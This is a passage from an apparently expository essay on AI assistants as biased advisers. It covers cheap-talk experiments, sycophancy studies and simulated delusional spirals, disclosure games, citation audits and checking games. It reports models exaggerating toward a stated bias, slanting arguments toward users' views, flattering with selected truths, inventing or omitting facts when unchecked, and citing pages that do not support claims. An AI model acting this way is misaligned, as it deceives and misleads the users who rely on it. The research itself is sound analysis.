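The extra information in the messages did not help receivers much. At biases of 1.2 and 2, their actions followed the state less closely than in equilibrium, even though the messages followed it more closely. At a bias of 4, receivers would have averaged 71.6 points by ignoring every message and choosing 5. They trusted the messages too much and averaged 65.8, while senders averaged 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5.

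Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of the participants into types. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. Other senders named the action they wanted, and more suspicious receivers corrected for this by subtracting the bias. Informative messages can therefore lead to poor choices when a truthful sender meets a suspicious receiver or an exaggerating sender meets a trusting one.

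People seem to reveal even more when they can write freely than when experimenters make them send numbers. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) let some senders write whatever they liked. The correlation between the receivers' actions and the state was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers, though the senders got most of the benefit.

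It is less clear how long over-communication lasts. Cai and Wang found no learning trend in a session of 31 rounds. But in the experiment in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), senders exaggerated increasingly and communication broke down. That game had two competing senders, and the receiver did not know their biases. Either difference could explain the breakdown, and users of AI assistants often face both.

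### Language models reveal even more

Language models depart from equilibrium in the same direction as people, but much further. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had models play the game described above, and the models typically announced the state plus b. They tested four models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Each model saw 200 values of the state at each of five bias levels and under several prompts, for 39,569 calls in total.

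The researchers divided the range of states into 20 equal bins and measured how much a message reduced the uncertainty about which bin held the true state. A score of 1 means the message removes all of this uncertainty, and a score of 0 means it removes none.

| Bias b | Intervals in the finest equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
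| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required message format in 16.4% of its replies. Messages carried less information as the bias grew, but at a bias of 0.12 they still carried about 4.5 times as much as equilibrium allows. Prompts that told the model to maximise its own payoff produced almost the same results as prompts that stressed honesty.

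At a bias of 0.12, for example, a user who took these numbers at face value instead of correcting them would have an average squared error of about 0.014. A rational user facing a fully strategic sender would have an average squared error of 0.035 in the best equilibrium, more than twice as much.

Misunderstanding the game does not fully explain this behavior. When asked for each side's ideal action, the reasoning models gave both correctly in 91% of cases and the other models in 65%. The models were also told that the equilibrium consists of intervals and how many there are. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The other two reasoning models did so in 20% to 64%, and the models without extended reasoning almost never did.

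Models that succeeded with the correct hint may have calculated the intervals or may just have followed the hint. To find out, the researchers repeated the test with a false hint that named two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the hint and gave the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 often replied with labels such as "Interval 9", so with the correct hint it may have calculated the intervals or just produced intervals for whatever number it was given. The formula is also standard, so the models had very likely seen it in training.

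An error in the analysis at first hid the effect of the hint. To estimate what a receiver would learn, the researchers' program took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from these numbers to the states. This worked for plain numbers, but with the hint, a model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in the next, and the program put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval solution in 80% of its messages, yet the program scored it as a sender with two intervals and an information value of 0.17. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the value rose to 0.54. They also added a check that reads the stated intervals directly from the text, without fitting. Users can make a similar mistake, because even a highly informative message can mislead someone who reads it by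 the wrong rule.

### Payoffs in prompts and payoffs in training

A payoff written in a prompt only describes an incentive. The model gains nothing when the receiver's estimate is too high, and the outcome does not change its weights. The models may have treated the bias b as one more number in an arithmetic problem, where adding it to the state is an obvious step. Or training may have made them less likely to withhold or distort information, which would act like a penalty for lying.

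The experiment also gave the models no good reason to be vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a statistical procedure as the receiver and fitted it to each model's own messages, so it could undo a constant exaggeration. Against this receiver, a sender that reveals everything loses only the square of the bias, which is 0.014 at a bias of 0.12, while a sender that uses the two equilibrium intervals loses 0.050. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not show what the models would do if vagueness reduced their loss.

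The objection is weaker for some commercial uses. A shop can deploy a general-purpose model and write its preference for larger sales into the instructions, which is close to what the researchers did. For such an assistant, the study is fairly direct evidence that a stated bias need not make answers vague. It provides little evidence about a bias that comes from training. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the shopping assistant invented product features far more often after RLHF, although nobody had instructed it to.

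*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) shows what can happen when payoffs do shape the sender. Two simple learning programs played a version of the game with six possible states. Each kept a running estimate of what every option earned and usually chose the best one, experimenting less over time. In 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels, the programs almost always ended up in or very near an equilibrium, and they communicated less as the bias grew. For biases between about 0.1 and 0.3, they settled on the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Above 0.3, babbling was the only equilibrium. Unlike the language models, these senders learned to be vague, which considerably strengthens the objection.

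*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) changes one side of this set-up. Its sender learns in much the same way, but its receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds as well as possible. When the two sides have the same interests, babbling does not last. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often for a particular state, the receiver's action after that message moves a little toward that state. The sender then gets a higher payoff from using the message there, so it uses the message even more. In simulations with 21 states, every run captured at least 98% of the possible gain from communication, including those that began with babbling.

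The researchers proved that a sender whose bias is above a small threshold can never settle on any equilibrium. In their simulations, the sender lumped the highest states together and kept exaggerating the rest, giving each state the message it had used for a higher one. The same escalation ruins exact answers about fertiliser, where "0.52" becomes "0.64" and so on. In the simulations, though, the receiver adjusted to every change, so the messages stayed informative, and at biases of 0.1 and 0.2 both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

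These programs were not language models and began without any language, whereas an assistant begins with words whose meanings users already know. Calvano and colleagues tried versions in which some receivers took messages literally or the sender was penalized slightly for departing from the literal meaning. The learning pattern stayed the same, and the sender came to use the ordinary vocabulary. The assumption that receivers keep up with the sender matters more. Few users could follow every change in a model's habits, and Calvano and colleagues expect that if receivers adapt more slowly than the sender, messages will carry less information and may collapse into babbling.

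## Claims slanted toward what the user already thinks

The garden shop's assistant had a reason to exaggerate only toward a larger purchase, whereas a sycophantic assistant slants its claims toward what each user already thinks. Someone who says their hydrangea looks hungry hears reasons for more fertiliser, while someone who worries about scorching the roots hears reasons for less. Training on approval ratings tends to produce this slant because people often rate agreeable answers highly. How much the slant harms users depends mainly on how well they know it.

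### Known slants, unknown slants and automatic agreement

Suppose a user leans toward a lot of fertiliser and says so. The assistant's report is

$$m = \theta + s,$$

where θ is the right amount and s is the slant. For illustration, let the user expect θ to be about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

A user who knows that the slant is always 0.2 can subtract it and lose no information, as with the language models that typically added b to the true number. The same is true of a known slant of 0.4.

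Now suppose that the slant is either 0 or 0.4, with equal odds. It still averages 0.2, but a report of 0.8 could now mean 0.8 or 0.4. The best linear estimate gives the report a weight of

$$w = \frac{\text{variance of the state}}{\text{variance of the state} + \text{variance of the slant}} = \frac{0.04}{0.04+0.04} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The user subtracts the average slant, which gives 0.6, and then moves only halfway there from 0.5, to 0.55. The average squared error is 0.02, compared with 0.04 without a report and 0 with a known slant. (If the state follows a bell curve, a more complicated rule reduces the error to about 0.018, because high reports are more likely to contain the larger slant.)

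An assistant that agrees with everything is even worse. Its answer depends only on the user's opinion and not on what the plant needs, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. A user who treats the answer as a second opinion counts their own opinion twice.

Many assistants probably agree automatically only some of the time. The pruning assistant from the first example said "safe" for 95% of safe plants and 20% of unsafe ones. Suppose it now agrees with the user half the time and otherwise answers as before. If the user thinks the plant is safe, the assistant says "safe" for 97.5% of safe plants and 60% of unsafe ones, and the likelihood ratio drops from 4.75 to about 1.6. But "not safe" is still strong evidence against the user's view, because automatic agreement never produces that answer. It remains 16 times as likely for an unsafe plant as for a safe one.

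### An experiment with 30 kinds of decision

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. They recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten of 30 tasks, most of which paid a bonus that depended on the decision. Participants decided, for example, how much to invest in a share fund, how much money to give a stranger, or how much tax somebody owed. After reading a task, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and its instructions imitated the style of products like ChatGPT. A ready-made opening message, which participants could edit, mentioned their leaning.

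The researchers had another language model read the conversations and record which of 201 listed arguments the chatbot had raised. Human raters agreed with these judgments 79% of the time. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning.

Yet the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without it, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to it narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and each group moved roughly half of that distance. There was at least weak statistical evidence that the gap narrowed in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in only one, where participants stated what they would pay for coffee. In tasks with a correct answer, errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

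Part of the narrowing may be mechanical, because three of the tasks offered only two options, and people on both sides switching at random would bring the groups closer. When the researchers used participants' stated certainty instead of these choices, the effect fell to about 0.14, still clearly different from zero.

Few experts had expected this. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% thought it would drive the groups apart. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made the second prediction seem more natural.

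In a third condition, the chatbot was instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning. It was now 59 points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported that leaning, and the share of supportive arguments rose to 77%. The gap between the two groups' choices was about as large as without a chatbot, so flattery did affect participants. Although their choices did not move further apart, the groups' certainty about which side the right answer was on diverged by 0.12 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat.

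Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that the market would produce more sycophantic assistants. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the one in the third condition. They found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. These comparisons cover only first replies, so they don't show how the models behave when a user keeps pressing a point.

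Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although the evidence for this difference was weak. By contrast, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people preferred sycophantic answers and trusted them more. Both results could be right if users like some agreement and existing models already provide about as much as they want. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their own finding this way.

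### Did users correct for the slant?

To explain the narrowing, the researchers propose a model in which users decode the slant. Two users expect different amounts, and the assistant slants its report upward for one and downward for the other. Each user removes the slant they expect and then averages the result with their own opinion. If D is the original gap between the users, s the actual slant and ŝ the slant they expect, the gap changes on average by

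$$w\,[\,2(s-\hat{s}) - D\,].$$

The 2 appears because any unexpected slant pushes the users in opposite directions. If s equals ŝ, the gap shrinks by wD, however large the slant is. Uncertainty about the slant lowers w, as in the fertiliser example, so the users move less.

Suppose one user expects 0.7 and the other 0.3, the weight is one half, and both expect a slant of 0.2. If the slant is 0.2, the gap between them falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the slant is 0.4, the gap stays at 0.4, which resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot. Any larger slant would widen the gap.

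The model also predicts that people who underestimate the slant will converge less. Participants who used AI at least weekly did converge more, by 0.26 standard deviations compared with 0.10 for the others. But they also found the conversations more useful, so they may simply have paid more attention.

The narrowing alone does not show that users decoded anything. According to the formula, users who expect no slant will still converge as long as the slant is less than half the original gap. With a slant of 0.1, the gap in the example would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Nearly four in ten of the ordinary chatbot's arguments were opposing ones, enough for participants to learn something even if they took it at face value. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment that also suggests users may not decode, since its participants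 tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who make that mistake will discount flattery too little and criticism too much.

### Simulated users who become certain of something false

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when flattery continues for much longer. They wanted to explain why some people became convinced of outlandish ideas after extended conversations with chatbots. One accountant came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

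In their simulation, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe and starts at 50%. The vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. A user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
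3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

A naive user in this model reasons perfectly but assumes that every report is honest. Each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so reports that vaccines are dangerous must outnumber reassuring ones by 12 before the user is 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level of certainty a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π.

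Almost no users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood with an honest chatbot (π = 0), but half did with one that always flattered (π = 1). At π = 1, the evidence had no influence, and users became certain of the truth or the falsehood depending on which opinion they happened to voice first. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot. The researchers also tried a chatbot that invented claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the flattering chatbot at every level of π above 0. Flattery did more damage than false claims alone because each reply reinforced the opinion that would shape the next one.

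We can see this feedback by calculating what a user hears once they hold the false belief so firmly that they voice it in every round. The table is an illustration that uses the simulation's settings.

| Chance π that a reply is sycophantic | Reports supporting the false belief: chatbot may invent claims | Reports supporting the false belief: chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
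| 0.25 | 55% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 52% |
| 1 | 100% | 64% |

Above 50%, the reports tend to strengthen the false belief. A chatbot that can invent claims passes 50% when π is about 0.17. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 50% to 70% across several leading models.

The last column shows one of the proposed remedies, a chatbot that flatters but never states a falsehood. It can still choose the more agreeable of its two pieces of evidence, and at least one of them points the wrong way 64% of the time. Naive users spiralled less often with this chatbot than with one that invented claims, but the rate still increased with π and was significantly above the honest baseline even at π = 0.1. Checking each statement would not help such a user, because every statement is true and the user would need to know how the chatbot had selected it.

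### Users who know about the flattery

The second remedy was to warn the user. An informed user in the simulation knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, but does not know π. They start by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply they update their beliefs about both the vaccines and the chatbot.

The warning helped a great deal. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the scale ends at 1.5% on the graph for informed users and at 60% on the graph for naive users. When π was high, informed users typically worked out that the chatbot was unreliable and their confidence stayed near 50%, so they avoided a false belief but learned very little about vaccines.

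Spirals were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became rarer from 0.6 upward, because constant flattery is easy to detect. A chatbot limited to true statements misled informed users more often than one that invented claims, and its spiral rate was significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces than invented claims do.

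When users with a correct model of their source become 99% sure of something, they are right at least 99% of the time. If such a user starts at even odds, the chance that they ever become 99% sure of the falsehood is therefore at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π they thought possible. Flattery can push the rate above 1 in 99 for some values of π, but only if the rate is below 1 in 99 for others.

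The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title therefore covers two very different results. Naive users spiral up to half the time because they are wrong about the chatbot, while informed users spiral about as rarely as 99% confidence implies. The researchers reply that small risks still matter for a product with a billion users, since 0.1% of them is a million people.

### Why the experiment and the simulations differ

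A typical chatbot in the experiment sent four or five messages, while the simulated conversations could last 100 rounds. In the simulation, five reports on the same side would raise a naive user's confidence from 50% to 88%, well short of a catastrophic spiral. Long conversations also seem to matter in real cases. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says the troubling cases are rare and typically involve people who use chatbots for hours on end, often without human contact. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) have begun to study the process directly in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which uses chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking to model how influence between user and chatbot builds up and fades.

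Pierre's remark about human contact points to another difference. The simulated users learned about the world only through the chatbot, whereas participants in the experiment could see the prices, odds or tax rates and do their own calculations. Outside evidence can stop a spiral. In the simulation with π at 0.5, 70% of the reports a convinced user hears support the falsehood and 30% oppose it. As an illustration, if each independent piece of evidence supports the truth 60% of the time, two pieces per round would offset the chatbot's average effect, and a third would slowly move the user back toward the truth.

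Some tasks also require evidence that people are unlikely to look for. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that sycophantic AI led people to beliefs far from reality in Peter Wason's task, where people try to discover a hidden rule. The researchers point out that people rarely try to disprove their own guess. A chatbot that supplies only examples that fit the guess doesn't give them the evidence that could disprove it.

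The users also differed in what they knew about the slant. Naive simulated users expected none, and informed ones had to estimate it during the conversation. Participants in the experiment may have had some idea of it from using similar products. This knowledge helps only while the slant stays roughly the same. The more sycophantic chatbot is an example of what can happen when the slant increases without warning.

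Finally, the two studies measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann measured average choices, which could move closer together even if a few people became dangerously certain of something false. They don't rule out harm in other settings, and they say flattery might have stronger effects in politics and conflicts between groups. The simulations count extreme cases but don't show how often they occur among real users. The experiment is the better guide for an ordinary question with a short answer, while the simulations are closer to the situation of someone who discusses a suspicion with a chatbot every night and with nobody else.

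### Making the user's signals costly

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, treat the user as the sender. They imagine two people who each tell a chatbot that they think their neighbour is watching them. One wants to find out whether this is true, and the other wants the chatbot to agree. Since neither loses anything by typing the sentence, both write the same thing, and the chatbot cannot tell which kind of user it has.

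They propose adding friction that pulls the user back toward uncertainty when a spiral seems to be starting. They assume that friction is four times as burdensome for a person who wants agreement as for one who wants to learn. The person who wants agreement should therefore push back, and this reaction reveals what the user wants. The system also saves a record of the user's beliefs while they are still moderate, and restores it if it concludes that the user is resisting.

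Beaumaster and Schrater tested this by extending the simulation of Chandra and colleagues. They ran 50 rounds per conversation, set π to 0.9 and lowered the confidence threshold to 90%. Without the system, 53.6% of users spiralled. Friction alone reduced the rate to 16.6%, and friction with saved beliefs reduced it to 9.0%. When they simulated both kinds of user, 0.8% of those who wanted to learn spiralled, compared with 38.7% of those who wanted agreement. In another test, GPT-4o played a highly sycophantic chatbot for simulated users, and the full system cut the spiral rate from 100% to 16.5%.

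The two kinds of user differ largely because the researchers programmed those who wanted agreement to undo 60% of every correction. Even so, the system identified the user's type correctly only 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Restoring a saved belief is also easy only in a simulation, where the program can overwrite the belief because it is stored as a number. A real assistant would have to infer the user's earlier belief from their messages and then persuade them to return to it.

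## Claims that the user can check

Alice the seller praises her product whatever its quality, so Bob the buyer learns nothing from her praise. Suppose she also has a laboratory report on the product, which she can hide but not forge. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that Bob can then learn the exact quality, even though Alice's interests are no closer to his than before.

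### Why silence becomes bad news

Suppose the quality is 1, 2 or 3, with equal odds, and Bob pays a price equal to the quality he expects. If no seller ever showed a report, he would pay 2. A seller with a 3 would rather show her report and receive 3. Bob then realises that a silent seller must have a 1 or a 2, so he pays her only 1.5. A seller with a 2 therefore does better by showing her report too. Only sellers with a 1 now stay silent, so Bob pays silent sellers 1 and knows the quality in every case.

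Economists call this process *unravelling*. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), it leads to full revelation if the sender can prove any true claim. This result also depends on several other assumptions, which often fail in practice.

### What stops the unravelling

In a 1985 paper, Ronald Dye studied senders who may have no evidence. Suppose half of all sellers have no report and cannot prove that they have none. Sellers whose report shows a 2 or a 3 still disclose it. Of the silent sellers, three quarters have no report and an average quality of 2, and one quarter are hiding a 1. Bob therefore pays a silent seller 1.75, and a seller who hides a 1 receives 0.75 more than her product is worth.

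Showing the report may also cost something. If it costs 0.6, the outcome depends on how Bob interprets silence. If he takes it to mean a 1, a seller with a 2 shows her report and keeps 1.4. If he takes it to mean a 1 or a 2, she stays silent and earns 1.5. His interpretation is correct in each case, so both outcomes are equilibria. Once the cost exceeds 1, she never shows a 2. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves more generally that an equilibrium in which everybody discloses exists only if the cost never exceeds the value of the information, and that equilibria with some silence can exist alongside it.

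Bob may also fail to draw the inference. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, senders showed good results and hid poor ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. If Bob kept paying 2 for silence, the seller would earn an extra 1 by hiding a 1.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines receivers who can choose only between a few actions. Suppose Bob faces a fixed price and buys if he expects a quality of at least 1.8. If every seller stays silent, he expects a quality of 2 and buys. A seller with a quality of 3 therefore gains nothing by showing the report, so a seller with a quality of 1 can also make the sale by staying silent.

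Finally, a seller with ten reports can show only the four good ones. Everything Bob sees is true, but he doesn't know how many reports exist. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* adds that a strategic sender may include some unfavourable evidence to resemble an honest one. The simulated chatbot that flattered users with true statements also exploited the fact that users didn't know what had been left out.

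### What assistants can offer as evidence

A citation looks like Alice's laboratory report, but a model can attach a real link to any sentence, whether or not the page supports it. Until somebody opens the page, the citation is cheap talk about what the page contains. An exact quotation is easier to check because the user can search the page for the words, but the search does not show whether the next paragraph retracts the quoted statement.

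Code is partly verifiable, because users can run it to see what it does with the inputs they try, but not what it does with others. A machine-checked proof is the closest thing to unforgeable evidence. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. The user still has to read the theorem, because the checker does not test whether the formal statement means what the user intended. Claims like the one about the hydrangea have no such proof.

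*Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, suggests that Dye's objection applies to missing citations. When the researchers sent questions directly to GPT-5.4-mini, it searched the web in only 50.3% of cases. Without a search, it cited nothing but still wrote answers averaging more than 1,300 characters. A missing citation may therefore mean that the model never looked for a source, rather than that it looked and found nothing helpful, so users can't simply treat it as bad news. Among the consumer products in the audit, 7.3% of answers had no source.

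Citations can also be missing where users need them most. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the resulting AI Overviews. No source appeared in 6.4% of the overviews for low-risk questions and 17.6% of those for high-risk questions.

Users also cannot see which pages an assistant read but did not cite. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a model apparently visited from those it cited, and warns against treating the displayed citations as a full record. An assistant that read eight pages and cited only the three that agreed with its answer would look the same to the user as one that found only those three.

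### Do the citations support the claims?

*DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research tools, distinguishes two measures of citation quality. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of all supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites. In its worked example, four of the seven citations are accurate and there are ten supporting links in total, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10.

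Agnoli and colleagues used a language model trained for this purpose to compare statements in the health overviews with the pages they cited. After correcting for the model's mistakes, they estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, although none of the cited pages gave that advice. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports another analysis of AI Overviews, in which only one claim in nine lacked support. The health questions were often long and complicated, which may explain part of the difference.

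Surface measures of citation quality can miss a fall in factual accuracy. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested AI agents that write long research reports and found that the factual accuracy of cited claims fell as the agents searched more deeply, while the surface measures stayed about the same.

Users also learn little about whether an answer is true from its number of citations. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of six models but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources second most often and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, but Agnoli and colleagues found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. A cited page can be wrong, and a model can add something true that the page doesn't mention. By checking a citation, users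 therefore test where a claim came from and get only indirect evidence of whether it is true.

### Do users open them?

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. The count covered only the first three links and only the next page each person visited, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. People also clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of these visits, and some of those clicks may have been checks.

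People seldom check references, even when they have a reason to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. The study was small, and the students had nothing at stake.

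Citations can influence users who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased their trust even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have been more suspicious from the start. If users trust an answer as much with random links as with relevant ones, its provider has little reason to make sure the links are relevant.

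### How much checking deters a false claim

Suppose the sender gains g if the user accepts a falsehood and loses L if the user checks and catches it. With checking rate q, a false claim does not pay if

$$(1-q)\,g - q\,L \le 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q \ge \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

(The earlier condition for expected penalties assumed that the sender keeps the gain even when somebody catches the falsehood later. Here the check comes before the user relies on the claim, so it also cancels the gain.)

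Users must check half of all claims if L equals g, but only one in ten if L is nine times g. If they check 1%, which is about how often people clicked on cited sources, L would have to be 99 times g.

When L is positive and enough users check claims, their checking also protects users who never check, provided the sender cannot tell the two groups apart. When L is zero, this protection disappears, because the sender expects to gain (1 − q)g from a false claim, which is positive whenever the checking rate is below 100%. Users who check are still protected, but only on the claims they check.

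Users have to decide whether a claim is worth checking. Suppose the hydrangea's owner can find out whether the assistant's "safe" is true by visiting a neighbour, and the effort of visiting counts as a loss of 0.3. If the claim is false, the visit prevents a loss of 3, so visiting is worthwhile when more than 10% of such claims are false. If fewer are false, nobody checks and the assistant can lie more, but if more are false, everybody checks and the assistant no longer gains by lying. In equilibrium, 10% of the "safe" claims are false, and users check at the rate g/(g + L).

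If the visit cost only 0.03, the share of false claims would fall to 1%, but the checking rate would stay the same because it depends only on g and L. Making checks easier can therefore make a strategic sender more honest even if people don't check more often. This works only if the sender responds to the risk of discovery, since a model with a fixed policy would keep making the same errors.

### MixTalk: some claims checkable, others not

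Most answers mix claims that users can check with claims they cannot. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five language models play MixTalk, a game that includes both kinds of claim. The sender, for example a job applicant's assistant, sees 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4. For some facts, its reward is higher when the receiver's estimate is correct, and for others, when the estimate is high. The sender chooses which facts to state and adds a short persuasive statement. Each claim reduces its reward.

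Half of the facts are checkable, but each check has a cost and the receiver can make only a few (two to four in the small games, three to eight in the large ones). Some of the checks are unreliable. The receiver then estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for that round. The game also had versions framed as insurance claims and used-car sales. Each pair of models played 90 rounds at each size.

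In the small games, several senders distorted facts more when nobody could check them. On the researchers' distortion scale, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.38 for uncheckable facts and 0.20 for checkable ones, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.21 and 0.04. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, scoring 0.17 and 0.21. GPT-4.1-mini scored zero on both but left out about half the facts by weight.

The researchers then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When claims carried no penalty and the receiver could check nothing, Grok invented and exaggerated facts much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every stated fact, Grok largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it saw the true values and least accurate when it could check nothing.

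Under the second rule, full unravelling would have left Grok with nothing to gain from omitting facts. One possible reason it did not happen is that the models, like the people in the 2021 experiment, did not treat silence as very bad news. In the small games, receivers estimated omitted facts to be only slightly below average. In the large games, three of the five receivers estimated them to be almost exactly average. Another possible reason is that stating a fact cost money in the standard game, so silence was not always a sign of something to hide.

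Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders are generally worse receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best senders and did poorly as a receiver. But GPT-4.1-mini was weak in both roles and GPT-5-mini did well in both, so results from five models give the conclusion little support. The researchers also gave Grok, as receiver, a summary of which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much they had spent. With this summary, Grok's checking costs in the large games fell by 18.7% and its overall payoff rose by 6.5%.

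### Asking a second model

A user who cannot check a claim directly can ask another assistant. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the models agree on 82% of questions. When they agree, the user can be 98.8% confident (81/82) that their answer is correct.

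If the two models instead err together on 6% of questions, both are right on 86% and they agree on 92%. Their agreement then justifies only 93.5% confidence, compared with 90% for one model alone. The shared errors remove more than half of the confidence that the second model would have added.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula behind such figures. If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

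$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

The 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. Measured correlations are lower, but far from zero. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 when open models judged false statements. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports 0.39 among nine models judging how sentences relate to each other. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports 0.46 among 15 models on a mixture of tests. To illustrate, the table applies these correlations to the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time.

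| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Justified belief when they agree | First model's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 0.25 (Gorbett and colleagues) | 3.3% | 96.2% | 68% |
| 0.39 (Kohli) | 4.5% | 94.9% | 55% |
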